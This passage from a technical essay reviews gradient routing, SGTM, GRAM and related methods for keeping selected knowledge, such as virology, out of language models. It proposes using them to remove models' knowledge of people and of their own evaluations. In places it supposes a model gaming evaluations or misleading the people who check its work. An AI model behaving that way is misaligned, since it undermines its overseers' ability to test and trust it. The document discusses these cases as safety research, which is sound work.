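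Both experiments started from a model that was already competent in English. Before any masking began, OLMo had presumably learned what an insult was, and had certainly learned what an author was. Wang and colleagues did not train a model from scratch with the mask in place, so they haven't shown that a model could learn such concepts entirely from masked text.

### Two results that seem to disagree

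Masking names left most of the facts intact, but masking medical tokens produced models that attribute botulism to peer pressure. This is probably because of what stayed unmasked. In the biographies, the facts about the author were still ordinary training targets. In medical text, the classifier flagged the disease and usually the symptoms, the cause and the drug as well, so the model had few unflagged tokens from which to learn a medical fact. Rathi and Radford's models kept only coarse distinctions. A probe could tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as in the baseline, but in small models trained with token filtering it was much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease.

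Explicit psychological theory looks like medicine in this respect, and masking a passage on cognitive dissonance would probably leave a model unable to explain the term. Observed behaviour is closer to the biographies, because a classifier might catch the word "jealous" but miss the slammed door that follows. This is an argument by analogy. Researchers could test it with fairly little compute by masking emotion words while training a small model, then asking the model to predict what characters do.

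Masking works best when nothing later in the text depends on the flagged token. Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise Masking*, applied it to private information in computer code at OpenAI. They masked stretches of text to which a public model assigned low probability, then fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model on the result. Given the first three-quarters of a private value, such as an account number, an attacker could recover the rest for 66.3% of values after ordinary training and 2.3% after masking. An account number is arbitrary, so it gives a model little help in predicting the code around it.

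Tyagi and colleagues also gave ten invented programmers one stylistic habit each, such as unnecessary parentheses. Masking cut the share of tasks in which the model showed the programmer's habit from 23.6% to 1.3%. This comes close to testing inference about an author, but they measured whether the model imitates a habit, and a model that no longer writes the parentheses may still be able to recognise which programmer uses them.

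Self-knowledge probably divides in a similar way. A model's release date or the name of its developer is nearly as arbitrary as an account number, and masking should stop the model from reciting it. But masking may not remove the knowledge of evaluations that matters. For example, if a news report reads "The scenario was a test, and the model declined to copy the file", and the classifier flags only "test", the model still learns to expect good behaviour after reading that word. A developer who wanted to prevent gaming of evaluations would need to mask the words describing the behaviour instead.

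### One model and no part to delete

Even a perfect mask would produce only the restricted variant of the model, with no set of parameters that a developer could switch on for alignment research or off for a chemist. Unflagged tokens update every parameter, so any knowledge of people they teach can end up anywhere in the network. If the labels missed something, the developer has no separate parameters to delete and must train again.

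Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that offering different users N combinations of capabilities through data filtering takes N separately trained models, and the same holds for masking. A physics assistant without knowledge of people and a machine learning assistant without knowledge of its own evaluations would require two training runs.

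Adding knowledge back is easier than this suggests. Rathi and Radford think a developer could train a filtered model and then teach it the missing subject fairly efficiently, although Roland and colleagues note that each such branch is another model to deploy. Removing more knowledge later is harder. Masking was about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford started it 40% of the way through training instead of at the beginning, so a developer who decides late that a model should also know less about people would have to go back to near the start.

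Masking has this limitation because it stops the loss on a flagged token from updating any of the network's parameters, whereas gradient routing still lets it update some of them.

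## Routing gradients into parameters that can be deleted

Gradient routing keeps the ordinary loss on every token, so the model still learns to predict flagged words, but mostly in parameters that the developer plans to delete. Cloud and colleagues tested it on language models in 2024, but it substantially reduced the models' general performance. In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues published a version that works considerably better.

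### Weighting the backward pass

Backpropagation treats a network as a long series of small steps, each of which passes its result to later steps. To find how the loss L depends on the output v of one step, it adds up the effects through every step u that uses v directly. Cloud and colleagues multiply each of these effects by a weight α, which the developer chooses. With a tilde to mark the altered derivatives, their rule is

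∂̃L/∂̃v = Σᵤ α(v, u) · ∂̃L/∂̃u · ∂u/∂v.

The calculation starts at the loss, where the derivative is 1, and works backwards. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary backpropagation. An α of 0 stops the gradient at that connection, and a negative α reverses it, so training pushes the parameters behind the connection away from the correct prediction. If two later steps contribute −2 and −1 to the gradient for v, the ordinary total is −3. Setting α to 0 on the connection that contributes −2 changes the total to −1.

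The developer can choose different gradient weights for each piece of text, or even for each token. The forward pass stays the same, so the model uses all its parameters to make a prediction even when training updates only some of them.

In practice, Cloud and colleagues set these weights at only a few places in the network. One line of code is enough for each:

`mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()`

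Here `act` is the output of a layer, and `detach()` returns the same numbers but makes the software treat them as constants in the backward pass. The two terms always add up to `act`, so the line doesn't change the layer's output. Only the first term has a gradient in the backward pass, and the line multiplies that gradient by `mask`.

### Expand, Route, Ablate

Cloud and colleagues turned this rule into a procedure for removing knowledge, which they call Expand, Route, Ablate.

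1. *Expand.* Add new units with random starting values to the MLPs in some of the model's layers.
2. *Route.* Train the whole model from scratch on all the text. On flagged tokens, shrink or reverse the gradient in the original units of those layers, so that the new units do most of the learning. On other tokens, train everything normally.
3. *Ablate.* Delete the new units, then fine-tune the model very briefly on text from the retain set.

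Deletion does some damage, which the fine-tuning is meant to repair. The new units take part in every forward pass, so the rest of the model can come to depend on them even for text unrelated to the forget set.

The first test used a 28-million-parameter model and 400,000 simple children's stories written by a language model. The forget set was every story that mentioned a tree, a forest or a woodland, about a fifth of the data. The team added 64 units to each of the first five layers and set the routing for each word based on how much more often it appeared in tree stories than in others. For "tree", they multiplied the gradient in the original units by −0.75. Their settings imply a multiplier of about 0.27 for "bird", which is common in tree stories but also appears elsewhere, and about 0.99 for "mom".

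They compared the result with three other methods. The first, filtering, trained a new model without the tree stories. The second, *representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), fine-tuned a normally trained model to scramble its internal activations on the text it was meant to forget. The third, based on an architecture called DEMix, gave each layer one MLP for tree stories and another for everything else, then deleted the tree MLPs.

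When every tree story had a label, RMU raised the loss on tree stories the most, but retraining on just 64 of them undid most of the effect. Filtering was the most resistant to retraining. Expand, Route, Ablate did about as well as RMU after retraining, once the team allowed for its general loss of quality. It beat filtering only when some of the tree stories had no label. A control model with the same added units but no routing lost almost nothing when the team deleted those units, so routing had put the knowledge of trees there.

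The method also made the model noticeably worse at stories without trees, and the damage grew as the team routed more text. When continuing a story about a kind girl named Lily, the filtered model was fluent, while the routed model wrote that "she saw a sad boy sitting bald man sitting heart empty". Given an opening about a big oak tree, the filtered model wrote a coherent story that treated the tree as a person named Bob who went shopping for thread. The routed model wrote garbled sentences, though one mentioned squirrels on a branch.

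### Twenty words from virology

The second test was closer to a real safety problem. Cloud and colleagues trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model on about 13 billion tokens of educational web pages. They added text from the biology part of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, to give the model some virology to learn. They routed only 20 tokens, including "virus", "DNA", "cell" and "vaccine", into 80 MLP units in each of the first eight layers.

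Deleting those units did at least as much harm to general ability as to virology. The loss, measured in nats (natural-logarithm units), rose by 1.69 on the virology text and by 1.94 on the web pages. The team then retrained the model on web pages for 32 steps to repair it, then on two virology passages for 20 steps to see how easily the knowledge came back. The lowest virology loss was still 0.182 above its starting value, which means that the probability of the correct token was about 17% lower on average. The loss on web pages was only 0.032 above its starting value, which corresponds to a drop of about 3%.

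With the 20 words excluded from the calculation, the virology loss was still up by 0.171, so the model had not simply learned to avoid them.

A reader on LessWrong, a forum where the team had posted a summary, objected that the two kinds of retraining were unequal. The model was retrained on varied general text but on only two virology passages, shown repeatedly, so general ability would be expected to recover further. The details in the paper support this objection, since the 32 steps amount to about 4 million tokens of general text. Cloud and colleagues accepted the criticism and repeated the retraining on the model's original mix of text, which included some virology. The loss on web pages returned almost to its old value, but the virology loss stayed about 0.1 nats above its old value, which means the probability of the correct token was roughly 10% lower.

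The revised result is fairer but much smaller. The mix presumably still contained far more general text than virology, and this imbalance may account for part of the remaining gap. The experiment is decent evidence that routing a few words can localize some related knowledge, but it falls well short of showing that the model had lost its knowledge of virology.

In the same discussion, the team agreed that their method hurt performance a lot. They expected to do better by masking the gradients of parameters instead of activations (the numbers that pass between layers). One of them estimated about a 40% chance that a modest change of this kind would give much more stable results.

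### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues made that change in a method they call *Selective GradienT Masking* (SGTM). It divides the parameters in every transformer layer into a removable group and a kept group. The removable group consists of a few attention heads and MLP units, along with the weights that lead into and out of them. Everything else belongs to the kept group, including the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input.

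What happens during training depends on the label of the text.

| Text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | Normal | Gradients of kept parameters set to zero | Removable only |
| Unlabelled | Normal | Normal | All |
| Retain set | Removable parameters set to zero | Normal | Kept only |

The treatment of the retain set is new. Expand, Route, Ablate did not train the model to work without its removable parameters, which may be one reason deletion did so much damage.

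A tiny network shows why it matters which gradients the developer masks. A removable weight in an early layer feeds two units in the next layer, one kept and one removable, and the output is the sum of the two units' contributions. The table gives the gradient for each weight on forget-set text, using invented numbers.

| Weight | Ordinary training | Mask the kept unit's activation | Mask the kept parameters |
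|---|---|---|---|
| Early removable weight | −3 | −1 | −3 |
| Into the kept unit | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Out of the kept unit | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Into the removable unit | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Out of the removable unit | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Masking the activation has two defects. First, the weight leading out of the kept unit still has a gradient of −2, because the mask only stops gradients that would pass back through the unit, and this weight comes after it. Forget-set text therefore continues to train a parameter that will survive the deletion. Second, the early weight gets the wrong gradient, −1 instead of −3, because the calculation ignores the weight's effect through the kept unit, which still contributes to the prediction.

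In SGTM, Shilov and colleagues compute every gradient normally on forget-set text, then set those of the kept parameters to zero. The kept parameters therefore learn nothing from the forget set, and the removable ones still get correct gradients. They do this in every layer, whereas Expand, Route, Ablate lets forget-set text train every layer without added units.

The difference in practice was large. When Shilov and colleagues tried to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the 2024 method finished training with about the same losses that a model trained on filtered text had reached a fifth of the way through its training. They also tried versions of SGTM in which all text could train some of the weights that lead out of units and heads. These versions kept more general ability but removed less biology for a given amount of damage.

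### Calibrated loss

Deletion can make a model seem to have lost more knowledge than it has. Suppose an ablated model gives every biology term a hundredth of the probability it should. That adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to the loss on each term, even though the model's remaining parameters may still encode which term belongs in which sentence. A small adjustment would recover that knowledge.

Shilov and colleagues therefore measure *calibrated loss*. A language model gives each token i in its vocabulary a raw score zᵢ before it turns the scores into probabilities. After training and ablation, the team adds a constant bᵢ to each score, so that

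pᵢ = exp(zᵢ + bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + bⱼ).

The team chooses one constant per token, 50,257 in all, to minimise the forget-set loss plus 100 times the retain-set loss. The large factor keeps the adjustment from improving predictions on biology text while worsening them on everything else. Each constant is the same in every sentence, so it can make "mitosis" more likely overall but can't help the model predict where the word belongs. Any extra loss that remains after calibration is therefore better evidence of missing knowledge than the extra loss before it. The team calibrates every model this way, including those trained on filtered text.

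Calibration only corrects for how often the model produces each word. It would not reveal knowledge that a model can use in its reasoning but doesn't express in its next-token probabilities.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The largest published test of SGTM used a 254-million-parameter model and 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with the biology articles as the forget set. In each layer, 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units were removable. Based on the dimensions given in the paper, that is about 4 million parameters, or 1.7% of the model.

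The comparison models were trained on filtered text. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, the subjects most likely to contain some biology. Every model was trained for the same number of steps.

To make the losses easier to interpret, Shilov and colleagues trained four unfiltered models of different sizes and fitted a curve relating loss to training compute. They used the curve to convert each loss into a compute ratio relative to the unfiltered model. A low ratio is good for biology and bad for the other subjects.

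| Model | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 0.05 | 0.93 | 1.10 |
| Strict filter | 0.04 | 0.33 | 1.15 |
| SGTM after ablation | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

SGTM removed slightly more biology than either filter, though the figure of 0.01 is uncertain. The smallest model used for the curve had about 2% of the largest one's compute, so anything below that is an extrapolation. The higher biology loss was spread across many tokens rather than a few words that the model had stopped producing.

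The middle column, which covers subjects close to biology, matters most for a model meant to do science. The strict filter removed whole subjects to exclude the biology in them, which reduced the model's effective compute on those subjects by two-thirds. SGTM reduced it by only 38%, because the model could still learn from those articles. Even the weak filter reduced it by 7%, since biology articles teach a model some medicine and chemistry. At any given level of performance on these neighbouring subjects, SGTM had the highest loss on biology of the three.

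On general knowledge (culture, geography, history and society), the ratio of 0.95 means that SGTM wasted about 5% of the training compute. The paper gives this penalty as 5% in some places and 6% in others. Either figure is very low by the standards of 2024, when a commenter on the post by Cloud and colleagues wondered whether any such method could ever bring the compute penalty below a factor of ten.

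However, the filtered models did better on general knowledge than the unfiltered one because they used the training steps saved on biology for other articles. SGTM gave up about 14% of the effective compute compared with the weak filter and about 17% compared with the strict one. A developer who can already label the unwanted text well would have to decide whether SGTM's better performance on neighbouring subjects is worth that loss.

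The team repeated the experiment with "Military and Warfare" as the forget set and history, biography and transportation as the neighbouring subjects. The results were similar. SGTM removed more for a given amount of damage than either filter, but ended with a higher loss on the text it was supposed to keep. This may be the published test closest to human affairs, since articles about wars often describe people making decisions. But a model that has lost the details of battles and regiments may still understand fear and ambition, which it can learn from biographies.

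All these results measure loss on small models. Shilov and colleagues say their models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous capabilities, so nobody knows how a much larger SGTM model would do on a biology exam.

### The full model can suffer too

The same training run should also produce a knowledgeable full model, but with the settings above, the full model learned biology poorly. Its compute ratio on biology was only 0.15 before ablation, probably because just 1.7% of the parameters had to learn from the biology articles while the rest of the model could not adapt to work with those parameters.

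Shilov and colleagues then relaxed the masking by letting all text train the embeddings and the weights leading out of the MLP units. They also raised the number of removable units per layer from 64 to 256. The ratio on biology before ablation rose to 0.70, with almost no loss on other subjects. After ablation it fell to 0.12, compared with 0.05 for the weak filter. The looser settings gave a much better full model but left more knowledge of biology in the restricted variant.

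A developer who wanted to remove knowledge of humans would face the same choice. The full model needs to understand people well to help with alignment research, and strict masking could prevent it from gaining that understanding. Looser masking would leave more of it in the version meant to lack it.

### Looking for the knowledge after ordinary training

It would be simpler to train a model normally and then find and delete the relevant parameters, but this has removed knowledge less reliably. Peter Hase and colleagues argued in 2023 that localizing knowledge doesn't help with editing it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) found that this depends on the method used to localize it. Guo and colleagues edited three models' knowledge of which sports various athletes play, changing only the parts that a given search method picked out. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.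 They then retrained each model on the true answers for half of the athletes and tested it on the other half. When the search had picked the parts with the largest effect on the model's answer, up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten information came back. Such a search tends to find the parts that turn a stored fact into an answer, so editing them leaves the fact itself in place. When Guo and colleagues instead edited the layers that look up the athlete's sport, only about 20% came back. But they had to identify those layers by hand, and knowing which sport somebody plays is much simpler than understanding people. Cloud and colleagues also tried to apply Expand, Route, Ablate to models that had already been trained normally, and couldn't get it to work. One of them suspected that it is too late once a model has settled on a way of representing concepts. Routing avoids the search because the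 developer decides before training where the knowledge should go.

### The same procedure for people and AI

Nobody has tried the full proposal, but a first attempt might resemble the published settings. For knowledge of humans, the forget set would contain novels, dialogue, psychology, advice columns and marketing guides. For self-knowledge, it would contain chatbot transcripts, articles about AI and papers on how developers test their models. The retain set would be text that reveals little about people or AI, such as software documentation and chemistry papers. Most of the web would probably stay unlabelled.

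The developer should route whole documents or long passages, because routing single words would repeat a weakness of loss masking. If only "lied" and "afraid" were labeled in "She lied because she was afraid", the kept parameters could still learn from the other words how people behave after lying. Putting the whole story in the forget set makes every prediction in it train only the removable parameters.

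But the removable parameters would then learn everything else in the story, including its grammar and the fact that kettles go on stoves. In the Wikipedia test this hardly mattered, because the kept parameters could learn English from the other 96% of the text. If the forget set contained most of the fluent prose in the corpus, the kept parameters would have to learn English from whatever text was left. A developer could avoid this by moving some of the fiction into the unlabelled data, but the kept parameters could then learn about people from it.

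The reserved parameters would be attention heads and MLP units in every layer, as in SGTM. The heads are probably important for knowledge of humans, because working out what a character wants often means connecting a remark with something several paragraphs earlier. It is hard to say how many parameters to reserve. The Wikipedia model had 1.7% of its parameters reserved for 3.7% of its text. At that ratio, a forget set with half of all tokens would need more than a fifth of the model, and more still if the full model were to understand people well. Text about AI is a much smaller part of the web, so the Wikipedia settings are a better guide for that subject. If each subject had its own group of parameters, the developer could delete either group alone.

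After training, the developer would save a copy of the full model and set every weight in the reserved heads and units to zero.

A pretrained model needs further training before it is a useful assistant. This stage often rewards answers that people like, and it teaches the model to speak as an AI. If the developer ablated first and then trained normally, the kept parameters could learn both kinds of unwanted knowledge, so the routing would probably have to continue. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes how to do this in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its answers. The model gets two small sets of extra parameters, one to keep and one to remove. When a detector flags an unintended behaviour, training blocks the update to the first set and doubles the update to the second, so that the total update is about the same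 size. To route knowledge of humans this way, a developer would need a detector that flags answers that earned their reward by appealing to the person who judged them.

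## Modules that can be switched off after training

SGTM divides a model into one part to keep and one part to delete. A developer who wants several versions, each with different knowledge, needs a model with several deletable parts that work in any combination. In July 2026, Roland and colleagues at the technology company AE Studio, working with the AI developer Anthropic, published a method for training such a model in a single run, called *Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules* (GRAM).

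### One expert for each kind of text

Giving each subject its own module is an older idea. Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (*DEMix Layers*, 2021) trained language models on eight kinds of text, including court opinions, medical papers, news and Reddit comments. They replaced the MLP in every layer with eight MLPs of the same size, called experts, and during training sent each document only to the expert for its source. The rest of the model, including the attention heads and embeddings, was trained on all the text.

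Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether switching off an expert removes the model's knowledge of its subject. They measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss, which is higher when a model predicts worse. In their smallest model, switching off the medical expert raised perplexity on medical papers from 12.4 to 18.6. That is about two-thirds of the way to 21.9, the perplexity of a model that had never trained on medical papers. They warn that removing an expert can't guarantee complete forgetting, because the shared parameters were also trained on its text.

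DEMix works poorly when some subjects have much less text than others. Each expert has to learn basic English separately, and an expert for a rare subject has little text to learn it from.

### A shared core with small additions

GRAM deals with this by keeping one large MLP in every layer, the *core MLP*, which is always on. Beside it sits a small auxiliary module for each restricted subject. If h is the input to this part of the layer, the output is

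h_out = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h),

where E₁ is the core MLP, the other Es are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Switching off a module simply drops one term from the sum.

Each training batch is labeled either core, if it contains general text, or auxiliary, if it contains text on one restricted subject. Two probabilities, *core robustness* (p_cr) and *auxiliary spread* (p_as), control what happens to each batch.

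| Batch | How often | Active | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 1 − p_cr | Core | Core |
| Core | p_cr | Core and one random module | Both |
| Auxiliary | p_as | Core and the matching module | Both |
| Auxiliary | 1 − p_as | Core and the matching module | Module only |

In GRAM, "core" includes the attention heads, the embeddings and the core MLP. Unlike SGTM, GRAM therefore has no removable attention heads, and whatever the heads learn from auxiliary batches remains after deletion.

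Auxiliary spread lets the core learn some of each restricted subject, which improves the whole model but weakens the separation. Core robustness trains the model to handle general text with or without a module switched on.

### Compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report their results as compute ratios. They first train an ordinary transformer on all the text as a baseline, and measure its loss on each subject about a hundred times during training. They then fit a curve to those measurements,

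L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α),

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are constants. Solving for s gives the step at which the baseline reached a loss of ℓ:

s(ℓ) = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀.

If ℓ_M is the final loss of the model being tested and ℓ_B is the baseline's, the compute ratio is

CR = s(ℓ_M) / s(ℓ_B).

For example, if s₀ is 0 and α is 0.1, the formula reduces to (ℓ_B/ℓ_M)¹⁰. If the baseline finishes with a loss of 3.0 on virology and the restricted variant has a loss of 3.2, the ratio is 0.52. The variant's loss is only 7% higher, but it predicts virology text about as well as the baseline did halfway through training. A loss of 3.78 would give a ratio of 0.10.

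### Forty-eight kinds of children's story

The first experiment used SimpleStories, a collection of two million short stories that a language model wrote on 48 labelled topics. The team gave four topics (deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions) their own modules and treated the other 44 as core text. The model had 26 million parameters.

For comparison, they trained five filtered models, one on the core stories alone and four on the core stories plus one topic each. They also tested DEMix and two two-stage methods. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) starts with a model trained only on core text, freezes it, and trains a small adapter for each topic. An adapter changes a weight matrix W to W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer numbers than W. *MaxEnt* starts with a model trained on everything and fine-tunes it to be as uncertain as possible on the unwanted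 stories.

| Method | Core stories | Topics kept | Topics removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

GRAM nearly matched filtering with a fifth of the training runs, but neither removed much knowledge. A ratio of 0.77 means the model without a topic's module still predicted stories on that topic as well as the baseline did about three-quarters of the way through training. Children's stories have a lot in common, so a model can learn most of what it needs for four topics from the other 44. Even perfect routing can't remove knowledge that the model also learns from the remaining text, which matters a great deal for knowledge of humans.

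The printed samples show the same thing. One prompt describes a boy at a holiday celebration with ten minutes left before a big event. With the deadline module on, the model wrote about a clock ticking down. With it off, the model dropped the deadline but still wrote about a nervous child with an audience. The boy's heart raced, and he wondered aloud whether his firework might explode while his friends listened eagerly. This is only one sample, but it fits what we would expect if the core stories contain many nervous children.

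The team also varied the two probabilities, auxiliary spread and core robustness. Raising auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 increased the ratio on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89, and on core stories from 0.90 to 0.97. A developer who cares most about removal would therefore keep auxiliary spread low and accept a slightly worse model. Core robustness works best in the middle of its range. At 0, the ratio on core stories was 0.98 with every module off but only 0.87 with one on, because the modules had never trained on core text. At 1, the ratio with every module off fell to 0.79, because the core had come to depend on an active module.

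The separation remained fairly good when Roland and colleagues increased the number of modules from 4 to 20 while keeping auxiliary stories at 20% of the training text. The core ratio stayed at about 0.88, kept topics scored between 0.89 and 0.91, and removed topics scored between 0.65 and 0.74. Removal became slightly less effective as the number of modules grew, probably because each had less text to learn from.

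### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

A more realistic test used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion core tokens of educational web pages, code and scientific papers. The four auxiliary subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The core MLP had 6,400 units per layer and each module had 640.

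The virology and physics text came from scientific papers, so a module might have learned mainly how papers are laid out. To prevent this, the team included general scientific papers, converted in the same way, in the core text so that the core would learn the format. The same precaution would be useful for knowledge of humans. A module for human behaviour trained on novels might mostly learn how novelists punctuate dialogue unless the core text also included some dialogue.

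GRAM and LoRA both gave roughly the same results as filtering, whether tested on core text, on the subjects they kept or on the subjects they removed. GRAM reached a ratio of 0.98 on virology with its module on, compared with 0.95 for LoRA. MaxEnt did worst because a little fine-tuning restored most of what it had removed.

Roland and colleagues also looked at individual words in a few sentences they picked as illustrations. In a sentence about a dormant herpes virus, switching off the virology module raised the loss mainly on words like "latency" and "viral", and barely affected the grammar around them. Virology has many specialized words like these, but a sentence about human behavior, such as someone changing the subject to avoid a quarrel, may have none.

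The team describes removing Lisp from the core code, but describes no similar search for virology in the core web pages, which came from the collection where Rathi and Radford found so much medical text. The core model and the filtered models must therefore have been trained on some popular virology. The module held what research papers add to that, so deleting it would leave the popular virology in the core. By analogy, a module trained on psychology journals would hold academic psychology, while everything the model learned about people from ordinary web pages would stay in the core.

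### What happens in larger models

The team then repeated the experiment at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They increased the core text in proportion to model size, from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens, and kept the auxiliary text at 1% of it. They compared versions that kept virology and removed the other three subjects. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size, and the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew. The team tentatively suggests that the ratio fell because a small baseline mostly learns general English, whatever the text, and a filtered model can learn that from other text, whereas a large baseline also learns the specialised material.

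At 5 billion parameters, GRAM scored suspiciously well on virology with the module on. Roland and colleagues trace this to a change in how they added up gradients. In the smaller GRAM models, gradients from core text had diluted the modules' updates, so the team had trained the modules on more auxiliary text to compensate. At 5 billion, they fixed the dilution but kept the extra text. In a check at 200 million parameters, the fix raised the ratio on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the ratio on removed subjects almost unchanged, so the anomaly probably has little bearing on removal. The two largest sizes had only one run each.

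Roland and colleagues caution in a summary of their work that larger restricted models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, even though the compute ratio falls. The earlier formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a small baseline has a loss of 3.0 and its restricted variant 3.2, while a large baseline has a loss of 2.2 and its restricted variant 2.6. With α still at 0.1, the ratio falls from 0.52 to 0.19, but the large restricted variant predicts the subject better than the small baseline does.

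A developer trying to prevent misuse may be content to keep the best virology capabilities out of public hands. The case for removing knowledge of humans depends on whether the model can still mislead the people who check its work, which is a matter of its absolute ability. A very large restricted variant might understand people much less well than its full version and still understand them well enough to mislead them.

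### Combining modules, and how LoRA compares

Each module can be on or off, so four modules give 2⁴ = 16 configurations from one training run. Filtering would need 16 runs. Although GRAM never trains with more than one module on when batches have labels, the modules didn't interfere with each other. Virology performance was the same with all four modules on as with the virology module alone. Switching on all four LoRA adapters lowered performance in every category.

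A module can also be partly on. Multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1 moved performance on its subject smoothly between the restricted and full levels without changing core performance. A developer could use this to give a model partial knowledge of people and test how much a task needs.

Otherwise it is hard to choose between GRAM and LoRA. When Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters, the results hardly changed, so they depend on how the modules are trained rather than how they are built. In an online discussion of the results, the team concedes that GRAM's advantages rest on two isolated experiments. LoRA is also simpler, because its core never trains on labelled auxiliary text. But that core is a filtered model, so it has the same problem as filtering when most of the corpus is unwanted text.

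Adding switchable modules to a finished model doesn't make its existing knowledge removable. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) describes adding 32 such modules to a frozen 30-billion-parameter model. It guarantees only that these modules don't run for users without permission. The guarantee doesn't cover knowledge already in the original model, which for an ordinary pretrained model includes a lot about people.

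### A removable part for every document

Roland and colleagues mention a similar method that Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan developed at the same time. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) calls the resulting models *NULLs*. The goal was to delete the influence of any single source, such as one newspaper article, from a trained model.

One experiment trained a one-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and treated each of about six million articles as a separate source. Every layer had 500 shared MLP units, which were always on, and a pool of 8,000 others called *sinks*. A random-number generator, seeded with the article's title, picked 100 sinks to switch on for that article. Two articles share only 1.25 sinks on average (100 × 100/8,000), so six million articles can use the same pool.

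Interference in the shared units causes a fact that appears in one article to be stored mainly in that article's sinks. The article trains both the shared units and its sinks, but millions of other articles keep changing the shared units, while relatively few change those sinks. The sinks therefore learn the fact first. Once they predict it well, little gradient remains to push it into the shared units, and any trace there tends to fade.

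When Ghosal and colleagues switched off an article's sinks, the model lost most facts found only in that article and kept those that also appeared elsewhere. Its behavior closely matched that of a model retrained without the article. The method also worked for the seven Harry Potter books, which the researchers treated as one source.

GRAM instead blocks some gradients from auxiliary text before they reach the core, and separates a few broad subjects. NULLs would do almost the opposite of what a developer wants for knowledge of humans, because they keep whatever many sources have in common. Thousands of novels show that an insulted person answers sharply, so that pattern would be stored in the shared units. NULLs look more useful for facts about one model. If a single report describes the tests a developer plans to run, switching off that report's sinks should remove those details, unless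 other pages repeat them or the model can infer them.

### One module for people and one for AI

For this proposal, GRAM would have one module for human behaviour and another for AI self-description. One training run would then give four variants of the model, with both modules, either one alone, or neither.

| Human behaviour | AI self-description | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Physics or chemistry assistant |
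| Off | On | Machine learning research |
| On | Off | Tutoring |
| On | On | Alignment research under tighter control |

Some text belongs to both modules. In a chatbot transcript, for example, a user may complain, and the assistant may apologise and explain what it can't do as an AI. If such transcripts train only the AI module, the machine learning assistant will learn how to calm an annoyed user. The developer could train a third module on such text and switch that module on only when the other two are on. This would match filtering, which drops a transcript if either subject is unwanted.

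Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive the further training that turns such a model into an assistant. The closest evidence comes from *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, which covers reinforcement learning on models of up to 8 billion parameters, but only on tasks with a single exchange. Such tasks give a model far less chance to learn about the person it is talking to than a long conversation does.

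### When the subject is in most batches

The four real subjects suit GRAM because each has its own collections, so the team could label text by source without a classifier. Virology papers came from a biomedical archive, nuclear physics came largely from a US government repository, and Lisp code has its own files. AI self-description can also be partly separated by source, but passing remarks about AI on other pages would remain in the core text, like popular writing about virology.

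Human behaviour doesn't suit GRAM's labelling because there is no separate collection of text about it. GRAM also labels text in large blocks. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, each routing decision covered 12 stretches of 1,024 tokens, or more than 12,000 tokens. A block of web pages that size will nearly always include text about both chemistry and people, whereas a block from a Lisp collection contains only Lisp.

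Suppose the developer labels generously and counts any block with much human behaviour as auxiliary. Let a be the share of batches with that label. The share of the core's updates that come from those batches is then

a·p_as / (a·p_as + 1 − a).

In the 800-million-parameter experiment, a was roughly 0.03 after oversampling and p_as was 0.5, so auxiliary text supplied about 1.5% of the core's updates. If a were 0.8, the same p_as would raise that share to 67%, and most of the core's updates would come from text about people. Lowering p_as to 0.1 would still leave the share at 29%. Setting it to 0 would eliminate these updates but leave the core only a fifth of the corpus to learn from.

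DEMix also gives some evidence that text in which people talk to and about each other is hard to separate from other text. In Gururangan and colleagues' largest model, separate experts improved predictions on computer science, medical and legal text but worsened them on Reddit comments, news and general web pages, which consist mostly of people talking to and about each other. Perplexity on Reddit rose from 28.4 to 30.6. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that these sources overlap more with the others, so a model gains more by learning them together.

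A finer-grained version of GRAM could label tokens instead of batches. After each forward pass, the developer would run one backward pass for the flagged tokens, updating only the module, and another for the rest, updating the core. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the second one would increase training compute by about two-thirds. Labeling tokens would also bring back the main weakness of loss masking, since the core would still learn about people from unflagged tokens.

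The developer could instead label only the clearest cases and leave most of the web unlabelled. Unlabelled text then trains every parameter, as in SGTM. When half the labels were missing, GRAM removed more of the unwanted subjects than filtering did.

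## What happens to knowledge in text that carries no label

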